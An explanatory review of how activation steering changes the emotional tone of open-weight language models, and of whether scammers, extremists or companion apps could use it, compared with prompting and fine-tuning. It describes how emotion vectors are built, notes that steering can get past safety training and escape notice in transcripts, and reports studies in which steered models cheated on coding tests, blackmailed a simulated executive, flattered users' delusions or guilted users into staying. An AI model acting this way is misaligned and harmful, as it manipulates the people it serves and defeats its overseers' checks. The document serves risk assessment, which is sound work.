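# Steering the emotional tone of open-weight AI models to persuade or exploit users

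## Activation steering, open-weight models and emotional influence

Activation steering changes how a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. Language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Steering can change, among other things, a text's affect, which is the emotion it expresses. Researchers have used it to make chatbots sound more joyful, more fearful or more like a friend. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can do the same, and many capable models are free to download. This has raised the worry that scammers, extremists or companies that profit from users' attention could increase a chatbot's warmth or urgency to get money, converts or screen time.

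### From text to activations

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model converts text into numbers and uses them to generate more text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one an ID from a fixed vocabulary; "cat" might become 1777. For each ID, it looks up a vector, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

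The numbers a model computes as it processes text are its activations. They change with the text, whereas the weights, the parameters the model learned in training, stay the same from one conversation to the next. Each layer reads a running list of numbers for every token and adds its result to that list, which researchers call the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token.

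Steering can work because some features of text correspond roughly to directions in this space of numbers. In older word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Sentiment behaves similarly, and a larger step along its direction makes the text more positive or more negative. Researchers dispute how far this generalises. Braun judges it almost certainly false that models encode all features as clean directions, but finds plenty of evidence that some features come close enough for practical use. Directions can also overlap, in which case steering one feature also changes another.

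The intervention itself is a single addition:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the steering vector and λ is the steering strength. The later layers then process h′ as usual. An emotion vector is a steering vector that represents an emotion, and researchers usually obtain it by comparing the model's activations on texts that express the emotion with those on texts that do not. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) compares λ to a "single fader" for the emotion, where raising it intensifies the tone and lowering it returns the tone to neutral.

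### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering

An operator (whoever runs the chatbot) can set its tone most simply with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and is usually hidden from the user. A system prompt changes only the model's input, so any paying customer of a closed model can write one without access to the model's internals. But because it is only text, the user's own messages can work against it.

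In fine-tuning, the operator trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. This changes the model's weights, so it then behaves in the new way without any instruction. Fine-tuning requires example data, computing power and either the weights or a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as a closed model that customers could fine-tune.

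Steering leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internals. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that steering involves modifying the model's internal state at every generation step. The developer of a closed model can do this, but an ordinary customer cannot. When the weights are open, anyone who runs the model can do it.

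Prompting a model is much easier than steering it, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had two reasons to use a steering vector in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They were studying relationship-seeking, a chatbot's tendency to act like a friend by showing a personality, simulating feelings, disclosing things about itself and signalling investment in the user. A steering vector let them adjust the strength of this behaviour in small steps, and made it harder for participants to talk the chatbot out of it. A scammer has little use for such fine control, but might benefit from a persona that holds up under a suspicious victim's questions.

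Steering also has drawbacks. Braun reports that a steering vector's effect varies between inputs, that on some inputs it is negligible or the opposite of what was intended, and that high strengths degrade the text. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) partly explains this variation by noting that an operator can reuse a fixed vector anywhere, but its effect on the output depends on the internal state it is added to and on what the later layers compute from the result. Operators can also combine steering with a carefully written system prompt.

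### Where steering came from

Activation steering began with image researchers, who by 2016 could make a generated face smile by shifting a model's internal values along a "smile" direction. Two later methods for language models were laborious. One from 2020 used a separate classifier for each attribute to nudge the activations, and one from 2022 searched for a new vector for each sentence it was to produce.

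In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a steering vector by subtraction instead of searching for one. They ran a model on a single pair of words, "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They then added that difference to the model's activations while it continued other text, which required no training. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

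Later the same year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied related methods to many concepts, including emotions, in *Representation Engineering*. They gave Meta's open-weight Llama 2 chat model more than 1,200 short scenarios written to evoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming the emotion. The model's activations formed a separate cluster for each emotion, and adding the direction for an emotion to the activations shifted the tone of the model's replies. Zou and colleagues did not claim that the model feels anything. Their evidence on tone was mostly sample replies, which is thin by later standards.

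### What open weights change

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run. People often call these models open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate because most developers don't release their training data or training code. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

When a company serves a closed model, every conversation passes through machines that the company or its partners control, so it can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving emotional tone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found the new version excessively sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy.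 OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, its own open-weight model, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A host, which is a company that distributes weights or rents out the computers that run them, can stop some casual users by taking a model down, but this does not affect the copies people already have.

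Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, concede that developers also lose the ability to monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source once the weights are public. The admission has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases such models itself. People who hold the weights can also undo a model's safety training.

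However, Tse and colleagues say the largest open models need so much computing power and skill that mainly well-resourced actors can misuse them. This is less reassuring for emotional tone, because researchers have studied it in models much smaller than the trillion-parameter ones developers now release. Diallo and colleagues steered emotions in a model with 8 billion parameters, Zou and colleagues did so in one with 13 billion, and Kirk and colleagues used one with 70 billion.

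Open weights also have benefits that can justify releasing them despite these risks. They let outsiders audit a model, let hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own premises, and let speakers of neglected languages adapt a model that its developer never tuned for them. Kirk and colleagues also ran their trial on an open-weight model.

### Persuasion, manipulation and fraud

A warm or urgent tone can be harmless, so an assessor needs a way to tell when it becomes abusive. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly as influence on someone's beliefs or actions that the person could in principle resist. It calls persuasion rational when it relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulative when it deceives people or exploits their weaknesses. In the paper's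 example, a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise is using rational persuasion, but one who shames a client about their body is manipulating them, even though the client may come away believing nothing false.

Fraud, which is narrower still, is the crime of deceiving someone for gain. For example, a caller might pose as a relative in trouble and ask for a bank transfer.

The coach may well do both in the same session, and El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. They also argue that sound reasoning can take feelings into account, so an emotional tone does not by itself show which one the coach is doing. A chatbot that sounds worried about a dangerous drug interaction, for example, may be helping its user judge the danger correctly. The difference depends on whether the emotion fits the facts and helps the person think.

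*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Google DeepMind researchers, bases its experiments on the same definitions. It separates two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to bypass someone's judgement, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or does something, and is worse off for it. The distinction matters for steering studies because a steering vector acts on the text, and evidence that the text changed does not show that any reader believed or did anything different.

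### Three abuses

Scams are the most obvious case, where the operator is a criminal who wants money or login details. The scammer could use a warm tone in a slow scheme to get the victim to like and trust a stranger before any request arrives, or an urgent tone in a fast one to get the victim to pay before calling the bank. The *International AI Safety Report* describes AI-assisted frauds that cost companies millions, but the tools it names are cloned voices and faked video. It also finds little systematic data on how common such crimes are.

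In radicalisation, the operator is an extremist who wants recruits or violence. Gaining trust matters most, since a lonely user may accept from a sympathetic companion what they would reject in a leaflet. The operator could then use urgency to push the idea that the time for talking is over. Jonathan Hall KC, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, has warned of chatbots that *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes as made expressly to seduce users into extreme beliefs. In his annual report, quoted in the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*, Hall adds that such bots already exist, "presented as fun and satirical models", and will promote terrorism if given the right prompts. This is a lawyer's warning, with no measurement of how many people such bots have won over. It also suggests that prompts may already be enough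 to produce such behaviour without steering.

Engagement farming means keeping people in a conversation for the operator's profit. The operator is usually a lawful business, such as the maker of a companion app, that earns money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. Warmth brings users back, and well-timed urgency stops them from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye 1,200 times to popular companion apps. In 37% of cases, the app replied with guilt, a teasing hook or another emotional tactic. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment, and the tactics made them more likely to say they would quit the app. That risk gives a company some reason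 for restraint that a scammer lacks. The study documents the tactics but does not show that any of the apps steers its model's activations.

### The questions in order

A fair assessment therefore has to look for the difference that steering makes, on top of what the same people could do without it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this marginal risk when it discusses the release of new models. For steering, it comes down to five questions:

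1. Does steering change a model's emotional tone, in a way that human readers notice and without ruining the text?
2. Does it do this better than a system prompt or fine-tuning? If not, an abuser gains little from it.
3. Does the change in tone alter what people feel, believe or do, and by enough to matter in a scam, a recruitment effort or a companion app?
4. Can anyone outside the operator's machines see that a chatbot is running with a steering vector?
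5. Can developers, hosts, platforms or courts stop it, or at least limit the damage?

The order of the questions matters because if an early answer shows little effect, the later questions become less important. For instance, if steering works only slightly better than a well-written prompt, a defence that catches only steering won't stop most of the abuse.

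## Measuring what an emotion vector does to a model's tone

To find an emotion vector, researchers usually average a model's activations at one layer over a set of emotional passages, do the same for neutral ones, and subtract the second average from the first:

v = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ h(yⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the emotional passages, y₁ to yₘ are the neutral ones, and h(x) is the residual stream for passage x. Researchers reduce h(x) to a single list of numbers by averaging over the tokens or keeping only the last token's values. They call v a difference of means. The steering equation is h′ = h + αv, as before, but with α instead of λ for the steering strength.

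Suppose a model's residual stream held three numbers instead of thousands. Two warm passages give (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), which average to (3, 2, 2). Two neutral passages give (1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3), which average to (1, 2, 2). Subtracting the neutral average from the warm one gives v = (2, 0, 0), so in this model warmth lies entirely in the first number. If the model is partway through a reply and h = (1, 3, 1), steering at α = 0.5 adds (1, 0, 0) and produces h′ = (2, 3, 1). The first number is now halfway between the neutral and warm averages. A negative strength reduces warmth, so α = −0.5 would give (0, 3, 1), which is colder than the neutral passages.

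The two warm passages also differ from each other in their second number, perhaps because one describes a wedding and the other a hospital visit. That difference cancels in the average, which is why researchers use hundreds of passages, but it cancels only if the passages vary in subject. If both warm passages had been about weddings, they might have given (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 2). The vector would then be (2, 1, 0), and steering with it would push the model towards weddings as well as warmth. Researchers call an unwanted factor like the wedding subject a confound.

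### Removing the confounds

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, twelve on each of 100 topics such as a delayed flight or an eviction notice. The instructions forbade the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. To make each vector, the researchers took the model's average activations on that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions, instead of an average over neutral text. This largely cancelled out the topics, which were the same for every emotion, and left only what sets that emotion apart from the others.

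They then ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which its activations varied most. This variation is unlikely to be about emotion, so they took enough of these directions to account for half of it and removed the part of every emotion vector that lay along them. In the toy model, if activations on neutral text varied mainly in their second number, this step would turn the contaminated vector (2, 1, 0) back into (2, 0, 0). The main findings held without this step, and the researchers think some confounds probably remained after it.

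A vector can also fail by tracking emotional words instead of emotional meaning. To test for this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message in which a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, moved the model's activations towards the "terrified" vector. They also worked out which words each vector makes more likely, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate", and "treasure" for "loving".

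### Preferences and sycophancy in Claude

This shows only that the vectors accompany emotional content. To test whether they change what the model does, the researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between the two activities in every pair. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity. Elo is the chess rating system, in which a player gains points by winning, and more by beating strong opponents.

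They then ran the choices again, adding an emotion vector to the activations on the words that named half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 77%, and a loss of 303 points lowers it to about 15%. They repeated this with 35 emotions. The more strongly an emotion was associated with preferred activities before steering, the more adding its vector raised an activity's score (a correlation of 0.85).

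The experiment on what the model would rather do is relevant to scams because it shows that an emotion vector can affect a model's decisions as well as its wording. A later part of the same paper finds this happening with sycophancy. The researchers gave the model messages in which users made very unlikely claims, and scored the replies for sycophancy and needless harshness. Adding the "loving", "calm" or "happy" vector made the model more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

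One user, for example, believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model attributed this to coincidence and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. Adding "loving" made the model call the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible" and ask what the user would love to paint next. Subtracting "loving" made it reject the idea more bluntly than the unsteered model had. Subtracting "calm" made it swear, tell the user they were having a breakdown and order them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

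An operator who makes a companion bot more affectionate may also make it endorse users' delusions, whether or not the operator wants that. A recruiter for an extremist group would probably want a bot that endorses delusions.

Steering can also change a model's behaviour without changing its tone. Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Changing the steering along the "desperate" vector from strongly negative to strongly positive raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Yet a sample transcript from the model steered toward "desperate" shows no clear sign of emotion, so someone reading it would have missed the steering.

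The 171 words only roughly cover the three tones that matter most for abuse. "Warm", "trusting" and "urgent" are not on the list, though "loving" and "kind" are close to warmth and "desperate" is close to urgency.

### The same axes in open models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, but the structure the researchers found in its emotion vectors is not unique to Claude. The vectors differ mainly in valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how agitated or calm it is), which psychologists also use to describe human emotions.

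Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found both dimensions in three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3. They calculated a difference-of-means vector for each of 27 emotions from a large collection of labelled texts. They then had each model rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and searched for the two directions that best matched the ratings. On these two axes, the emotion vectors form a rough circle, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief. Psychologists have drawn a similar circle for people since 1980. The valence axis matched human ratings of 44,728 English words fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but the arousal axis matched them only weakly (0.23), perhaps because it is hard to tell from a single word out of context how agitated its writer is.

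Steering along the axes changed the text much as expected. The researchers used 130 emotionally neutral prompts and scored the affect of the replies with two pieces of software, but no human readers checked the results. On a scale from 1 to 5, valence steering raised the pleasantness of the replies by up to 0.75 and lowered it by up to 0.73. Arousal steering raised agitation by up to 0.50 but lowered it by only 0.16. Pushing valence in either direction also made the text more agitated, as strongly pleasant or unpleasant writing tends to be.

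The same study measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion. On the Political Typology set, the model (apparently Llama) picked the user's answer 78% of the time without steering. Raising arousal increased this to 84%, and lowering it reduced the rate to 61%. On a set of philosophy questions, the rate ranged only from 65% to 71%. Steering along random directions barely changed the rates, which suggests the effect comes from arousal rather than from disturbing the model in general. Steering reduced sycophancy more than it increased it, since the model already agreed with the user so often that there was little room for an increase.

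This seems to contradict the Claude result, where adding "calm" increased sycophancy. The difference may come from the vectors, the tests or the models. Calm is pleasant as well as quiet, so a "calm" vector raises valence while it lowers arousal. One test had the model choose answers on a political questionnaire, while the other had it reply to someone who thinks their paintings come true. Whatever the reason, an assessor cannot assume that a vector with a given name will have the same side effects in another model.

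### How reliably the tone appears

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, measured how often steering produces the intended emotion. They wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and instructed the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to respond to each event with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They averaged the six responses to the same event and subtracted that average from each one, which removed the effect of the event and left the emotion. They then dropped the instruction, added the resulting emotion vectors, and tested the model on 480 new events.

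The steered replies had the intended emotion 91% of the time, according to an AI judge whose verdicts the researchers checked by hand. The test is demanding because it includes cases such as responding angrily to good news. The rate was 68% for surprise and above 93% for each of the other five emotions.

The researchers also traced each emotion to what they call a circuit, a small set of neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) spread through the model's layers. Switching off a few of the highest-ranked neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion inside the model, whereas switching off random ones had almost no effect. Adding one vector to the residual stream had succeeded 91% of the time. Boosting the circuits directly raised that to 99.65%, and to 100% for surprise. A one-line instruction, which requires no access to the model's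 internals, already scored about 99% on the same events.

The result only partly held for a second model, Qwen2.5 7B. Steering succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training has made the model harder to steer toward negative emotions.

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the resistance is strong. Steering the same Qwen model with a different kind of vector raised its score for expressed anger from 65 to 83 out of 100, and its score for disgust from 55 to 78. The scenarios already suited the target emotion, which made the task easier, but it would still be unwise to rely on ordinary safety training to keep a model from sounding angry or afraid.

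Yong and colleagues are also the only ones among these researchers to have steered for trust. At the highest strength, the trust score rose from 76 to 86 in the small Qwen model and from 75 to 89 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it did not change in the largest model they tried. The score comes mostly from an AI judge and measures the trust that the text expresses, not any trust it inspires in a reader. As the paper describes the method, the researchers subtract the average shift for each emotion before they extract the vector. A difference of means would keep that average, so it is hard to know what the remaining direction represents.

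### Empathy is not a single dial

An operator who wants a chatbot to seem caring would probably aim for empathy. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a scheme from research on online peer support that divides empathy into three parts: acknowledging someone's feelings, showing an understanding of their situation, and asking questions that invite them to say more. For each part, they subtracted the average activations on 100 low-scoring human replies from the average on 100 high-scoring ones, then used the resulting vectors to steer three open-weight models.

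In all three models, every vector raised the part of empathy it was meant to raise, but raising one part could lower another. In Llama, the vector for asking questions raised the score for questions by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.23. Such trade-offs arise partly because the vector for understanding points partly away from the other two in all three models, so adding either of those reduces understanding somewhat. The vectors for questions and acknowledgement are nearly independent, and the researchers suspect that each simply leaves less room in the reply for the other.

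This complicates the earlier idea of a persona vector. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracted one direction for each character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Ha and colleagues point out that this approach treats each trait as a single axis that an operator can adjust independently. That may be accurate enough for some traits, but with empathy, a chatbot that becomes more caring in one respect may become less so in another, and a single overall score would not show both changes.

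Giving the models a persona in the prompt changed the empathy scores a great deal, but only about 3% of the resulting change in activations lay along the three empathy directions. A prompt and a vector can therefore produce similarly caring replies through different changes in activations.

### What human readers noticed

Most of these results depend on software or AI judges. Diallo and colleagues ran what they describe as the first human evaluation of activation steering for emotional tone. They used an uncensored version of Llama 3 because it responded better to steering than the standard version. They steered it towards each of six emotions at eight strengths, starting from zero, as it answered 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business.

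The 190 participants were native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotion in text. Each read the 48 texts for one prompt in random order, and rated every text from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for how easy it was to understand. This produced more than 7,000 ratings. The mean ratings for the emotion that the researchers were aiming at were:

| Target emotion | No steering | Strongest steering |
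|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

People clearly noticed fear and disgust. They noticed joy, sadness and anger less, and didn't notice surprise at all. Joy started high because the unsteered model was already cheerful.

The right-hand column makes the method look better than it is, because the strongest steering also damaged the text. Readability held up until a little under half of the maximum strength and then declined, most steeply for disgust and surprise. Diallo and colleagues report that moderate steering still reliably amplified the target emotions while keeping the text clear, but the rises of about four points for fear and disgust occurred in text that readers found harder to follow. Text steered toward joy or sadness lost little clarity even at maximum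 strength.

Steering also added unintended emotions. Texts steered towards anger seemed more disgusted and sadder to readers, and texts steered towards fear seemed sadder. An emotion vector is therefore a less precise control than its name suggests, though this might not matter much to a scammer, since a victim who is frightened and sad may be as pliable as one who is only frightened.

Individual readers also disagreed considerably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions that could be steered successfully. Averaging ten raters raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87. An operator can therefore predict a group's average reading of a steered message much better than one person's.

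Participants rated six emotions, but not warmth, trust or urgency. Joy and fear are the closest of the six, though not very close. For example, a fake bank's message that an account will close at midnight is urgent, but it works better if it doesn't sound frightened. Participants also rated the emotions the text conveyed, not the ones they felt. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking vector is closer to warmth, and people encountered its effects in real conversations.

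### What a sound measurement needs

Measuring at only one strength can mislead, because stronger steering does not always produce a stronger effect. The human ratings of joy peaked at 4.63 when steering was just below its maximum strength, then fell. Moderate steering toward anger made Claude more likely to blackmail an executive in a simulated company, but strong steering made it tell everyone his secret instead, which destroyed its leverage. So a test has to cover a range of strengths, including zero and preferably negative ones, and set that range separately for each model. Sun and colleagues needed about seven times the strength in Qwen3 that they used in Llama to get comparable changes in behaviour.

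Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so a test needs to compare the emotion vector with random vectors of the same length. Berg and Kaiser (2026) made this comparison in seven open-weight models in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They built a valence vector from passages about states such as serenity and dread, removed from it the main directions of variation in neutral text, and scaled each random vector to the valence vector's length at the same steering strength. They then tested whether a model would choose a meaningless "zone" that they had earlier paired with pleasant steering. The valence vector shifted these choices, while the random vectors had much smaller effects that centred near zero.

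Software is faster and cheaper than human raters and often agrees with them, but human ratings are still needed to check its scores. In a study by Diallo and colleagues, average human and software scores for fear, disgust and sadness rose almost together, but the software barely detected the anger that people noticed and classified much of it as disgust. Automatic judges also disagree with one another. When Ha and colleagues steered for understanding, their classifier recorded gains of 0.16 to 0.35 at moderate strength. An AI judge found almost no change in the same replies, partly because it had given the unsteered replies nearly full marks, and human ratings would be needed to tell which of the two was right.

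The last requirement is to check that the steered text still makes sense and keeps its original meaning. Software may well give a garbled string of frightened words a high score for fear. At the strongest steering, the software's scores for fear, disgust and joy approached their maximum, while no average human rating went above 5 out of 7. Meaning can drift even when the sentences stay fluent. Yong and colleagues had an AI judge compare steered replies with the originals, and consistency fell from 91 out of 100 at their lowest strength to 77 at their highest. An operator who needs a victim to follow exact payment instructions could tolerate little drift. To deal with garbling, Berg and Kaiser limit each model to the strongest steering that still produces coherent text.

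Their experiment also shows that testing one reply at a time may miss lasting effects of steering. They switched the steering off before the model made its choice and kept every visible word identical between conditions. In five of the seven models, the earlier steering still had a robust effect on the choice, through intermediate results the model had stored while processing the conversation. Diallo and colleagues tested single replies, so they did not measure whether a steered tone builds up, fades or changes character over weeks of messages, as in a romance scam or on a companion app.

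## Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning

Anyone who wants a chatbot to sound warm or urgent can tell it to, so steering adds to the danger only if it does something a written instruction or fine-tuning cannot. In the test by Wang and colleagues, a one-line instruction did better than a steering vector. Instructions also mostly do better in broader comparisons, though steering has an advantage in a few situations.

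### Strength of emotion and quality of text

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared all three methods on four open-weight models. Their prompts either named the emotion to express or also gave examples of it. They fine-tuned the models on emotional text, and steered them by adding vectors either at a few layers or at every layer. The models then described their feelings, invented memories and completed ambiguous stories. GPT-4o judged whether each reply expressed the intended emotion, and rated the text from 1 to 5. Human annotators ranked the methods in much the same order. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

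| Method | Replies with the intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Instruction | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Instruction with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Steering at a few layers | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Strong steering at every layer | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Steering beat the best prompt only at a strength that ruined the text. At a strength that kept the text readable, it did about as well as a bare instruction, and the writing was slightly worse. The other three models showed the same pattern. A scammer posing as a bank employee would gain little from the strength that ruined the text, because a victim would notice the broken English before the emotional tone.

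Steering did better at changing the model's personality. When used to make the model more or less extraverted, steering at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on two of three measures.

### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, looked for a pattern in what steering does well. They tried 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and compared steering with a one-line prompt that told the model who to be. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

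| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can shift a disposition the model already has, but can't supply knowledge. A model can sound agreeable just by changing its manner, but to play Marie Curie it also needs facts about her life. Similarly, if a fraudster used a model to pose as someone's grandson, a vector might make the "grandson" sound frightened, but his name, his school and a story about a car crash would have to come from a prompt.

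The misalignment row is the most worrying because it includes manipulation. Bas and Novak warn that anyone with access to a model's activations can get past its safety training with simple arithmetic. However, steering beat a one-line prompt by only two points on average, so the prompt had mostly got past the safety training too. Steering had a large lead on some individual behaviours, the largest being over 60 points on making things up.

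Steering produced much worse text than prompting. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the user's question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. These low scores are best read as the result of steering without much tuning, and a careful operator could probably do better. The averages cover all trials and may include very strong steering, which drove coherence close to zero. Bas and Novak also steered every behaviour at the same layer, whereas Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that the choice of layer matters a great deal.

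### A test with something at stake

These studies measured the text, not its effect on the recipient. *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) came closer to measuring that effect by having a steered model negotiate. Llama 3.1 8B played the buyer in 5,155 negotiations taken from Craigslist, a classified-ads site, and another language model, Mistral 7B, played the seller. The researchers first identified the layers and tokens that most influenced polite bargaining, then added the steering vector only there.

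Steering made the buyer much more polite. The share of its messages expressing gratitude rose from 15% to 44%, the share with apologies from 8% to 31%, and the share with indirect requests ("would you be open to...") from 11% to 37%. The rate of agreement did not change significantly, but the buyer's price improved from 0.31% worse than in the original negotiation to 0.52% better, a difference of less than two dollars on a $200 bicycle.

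The steered buyer apologised more and made more indirect requests than a buyer prompted to bargain politely and skilfully, but the two did not differ significantly in gratitude, agreement rate or price. In 515 longer negotiations, the steered buyer showed more of all three kinds of politeness than the prompted buyer. It still reached no more agreements and got no better prices, even though the seller was instructed to respond to the buyer's tone and to consider a counter-offer if the buyer was polite and gave good reasons. A human seller might react differently.

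The same paper has the best evidence in favour of steering. Human raters scored emotionally supportive replies from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.53 for steered replies, 2.54 for unsteered ones and 2.20 for prompted ones. Oddly, a prompt asking for empathy did worse than no prompt. One possible reason is that the steered model may not have had instruction training, in which case it would follow any prompt poorly. The paper calls it just "Llama-3.1-8B", but calls the seller "Mistral-7B-Instruct". The groups were also small, at 12 to 46 replies each, and in longer conversations the difference between steering and prompting was not significant.

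Some steered replies were inappropriately warm. When asked who was going sledding, one steered model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." Chebrolu and colleagues point out that a fixed vector pushes the model towards a trait whether or not it suits the conversation. A prompted model can adjust its warmth to suit the conversation, which is an advantage for anyone trying to win a stranger's trust.

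### Cost, skill and control of intensity

A prompt costs a few minutes of writing, and changing it is just as quick.

Fine-tuning takes more resources. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used 3,667 rewritten chatbot replies and two or three data-centre GPUs to make models warmer. These resources are well within reach of a small company or an organised gang. A fine-tuned model runs on standard software like any other. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service.

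A steering vector takes fewer resources to make than a fine-tuned model. Bas and Novak used 200 example replies per behaviour, and Chebrolu and colleagues used as few as 22 short texts. Most of the effort goes into finding a layer and strength that work, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe as nontrivial. Whoever does this must know how to read and change a model's activations, and must judge the results. But only one person needs to do the search, because the finished vector is a small file that others can use with the same model.

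Steering offers the finest control over the intensity of emotion. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked for more intense emotion in the prompt, the share of replies with the intended emotion rose by only about three percentage points. With a vector, the expressed emotion rose steadily as they increased the strength. Fine-tuning was in between. More training produced more emotion while the text stayed fluent, but the operator has to choose the amount of training before deploying the model. In the models trained to be warm, most of the gain in warmth came early in training, after which warmth levelled off.

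Of the three kinds of abuser, the operator of a companion app probably has the most use for this control. The operator could test slightly different degrees of warmth on thousands of users, then adopt the one that kept people using the app longest.

### When the user pushes back

Users can override a system prompt with their own messages, which is partly why Kirk and colleagues chose a steering vector for their trial. In an example from *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the system prompt specified plain English, but the model returned JSON, a format for computer data, when the user asked for it.

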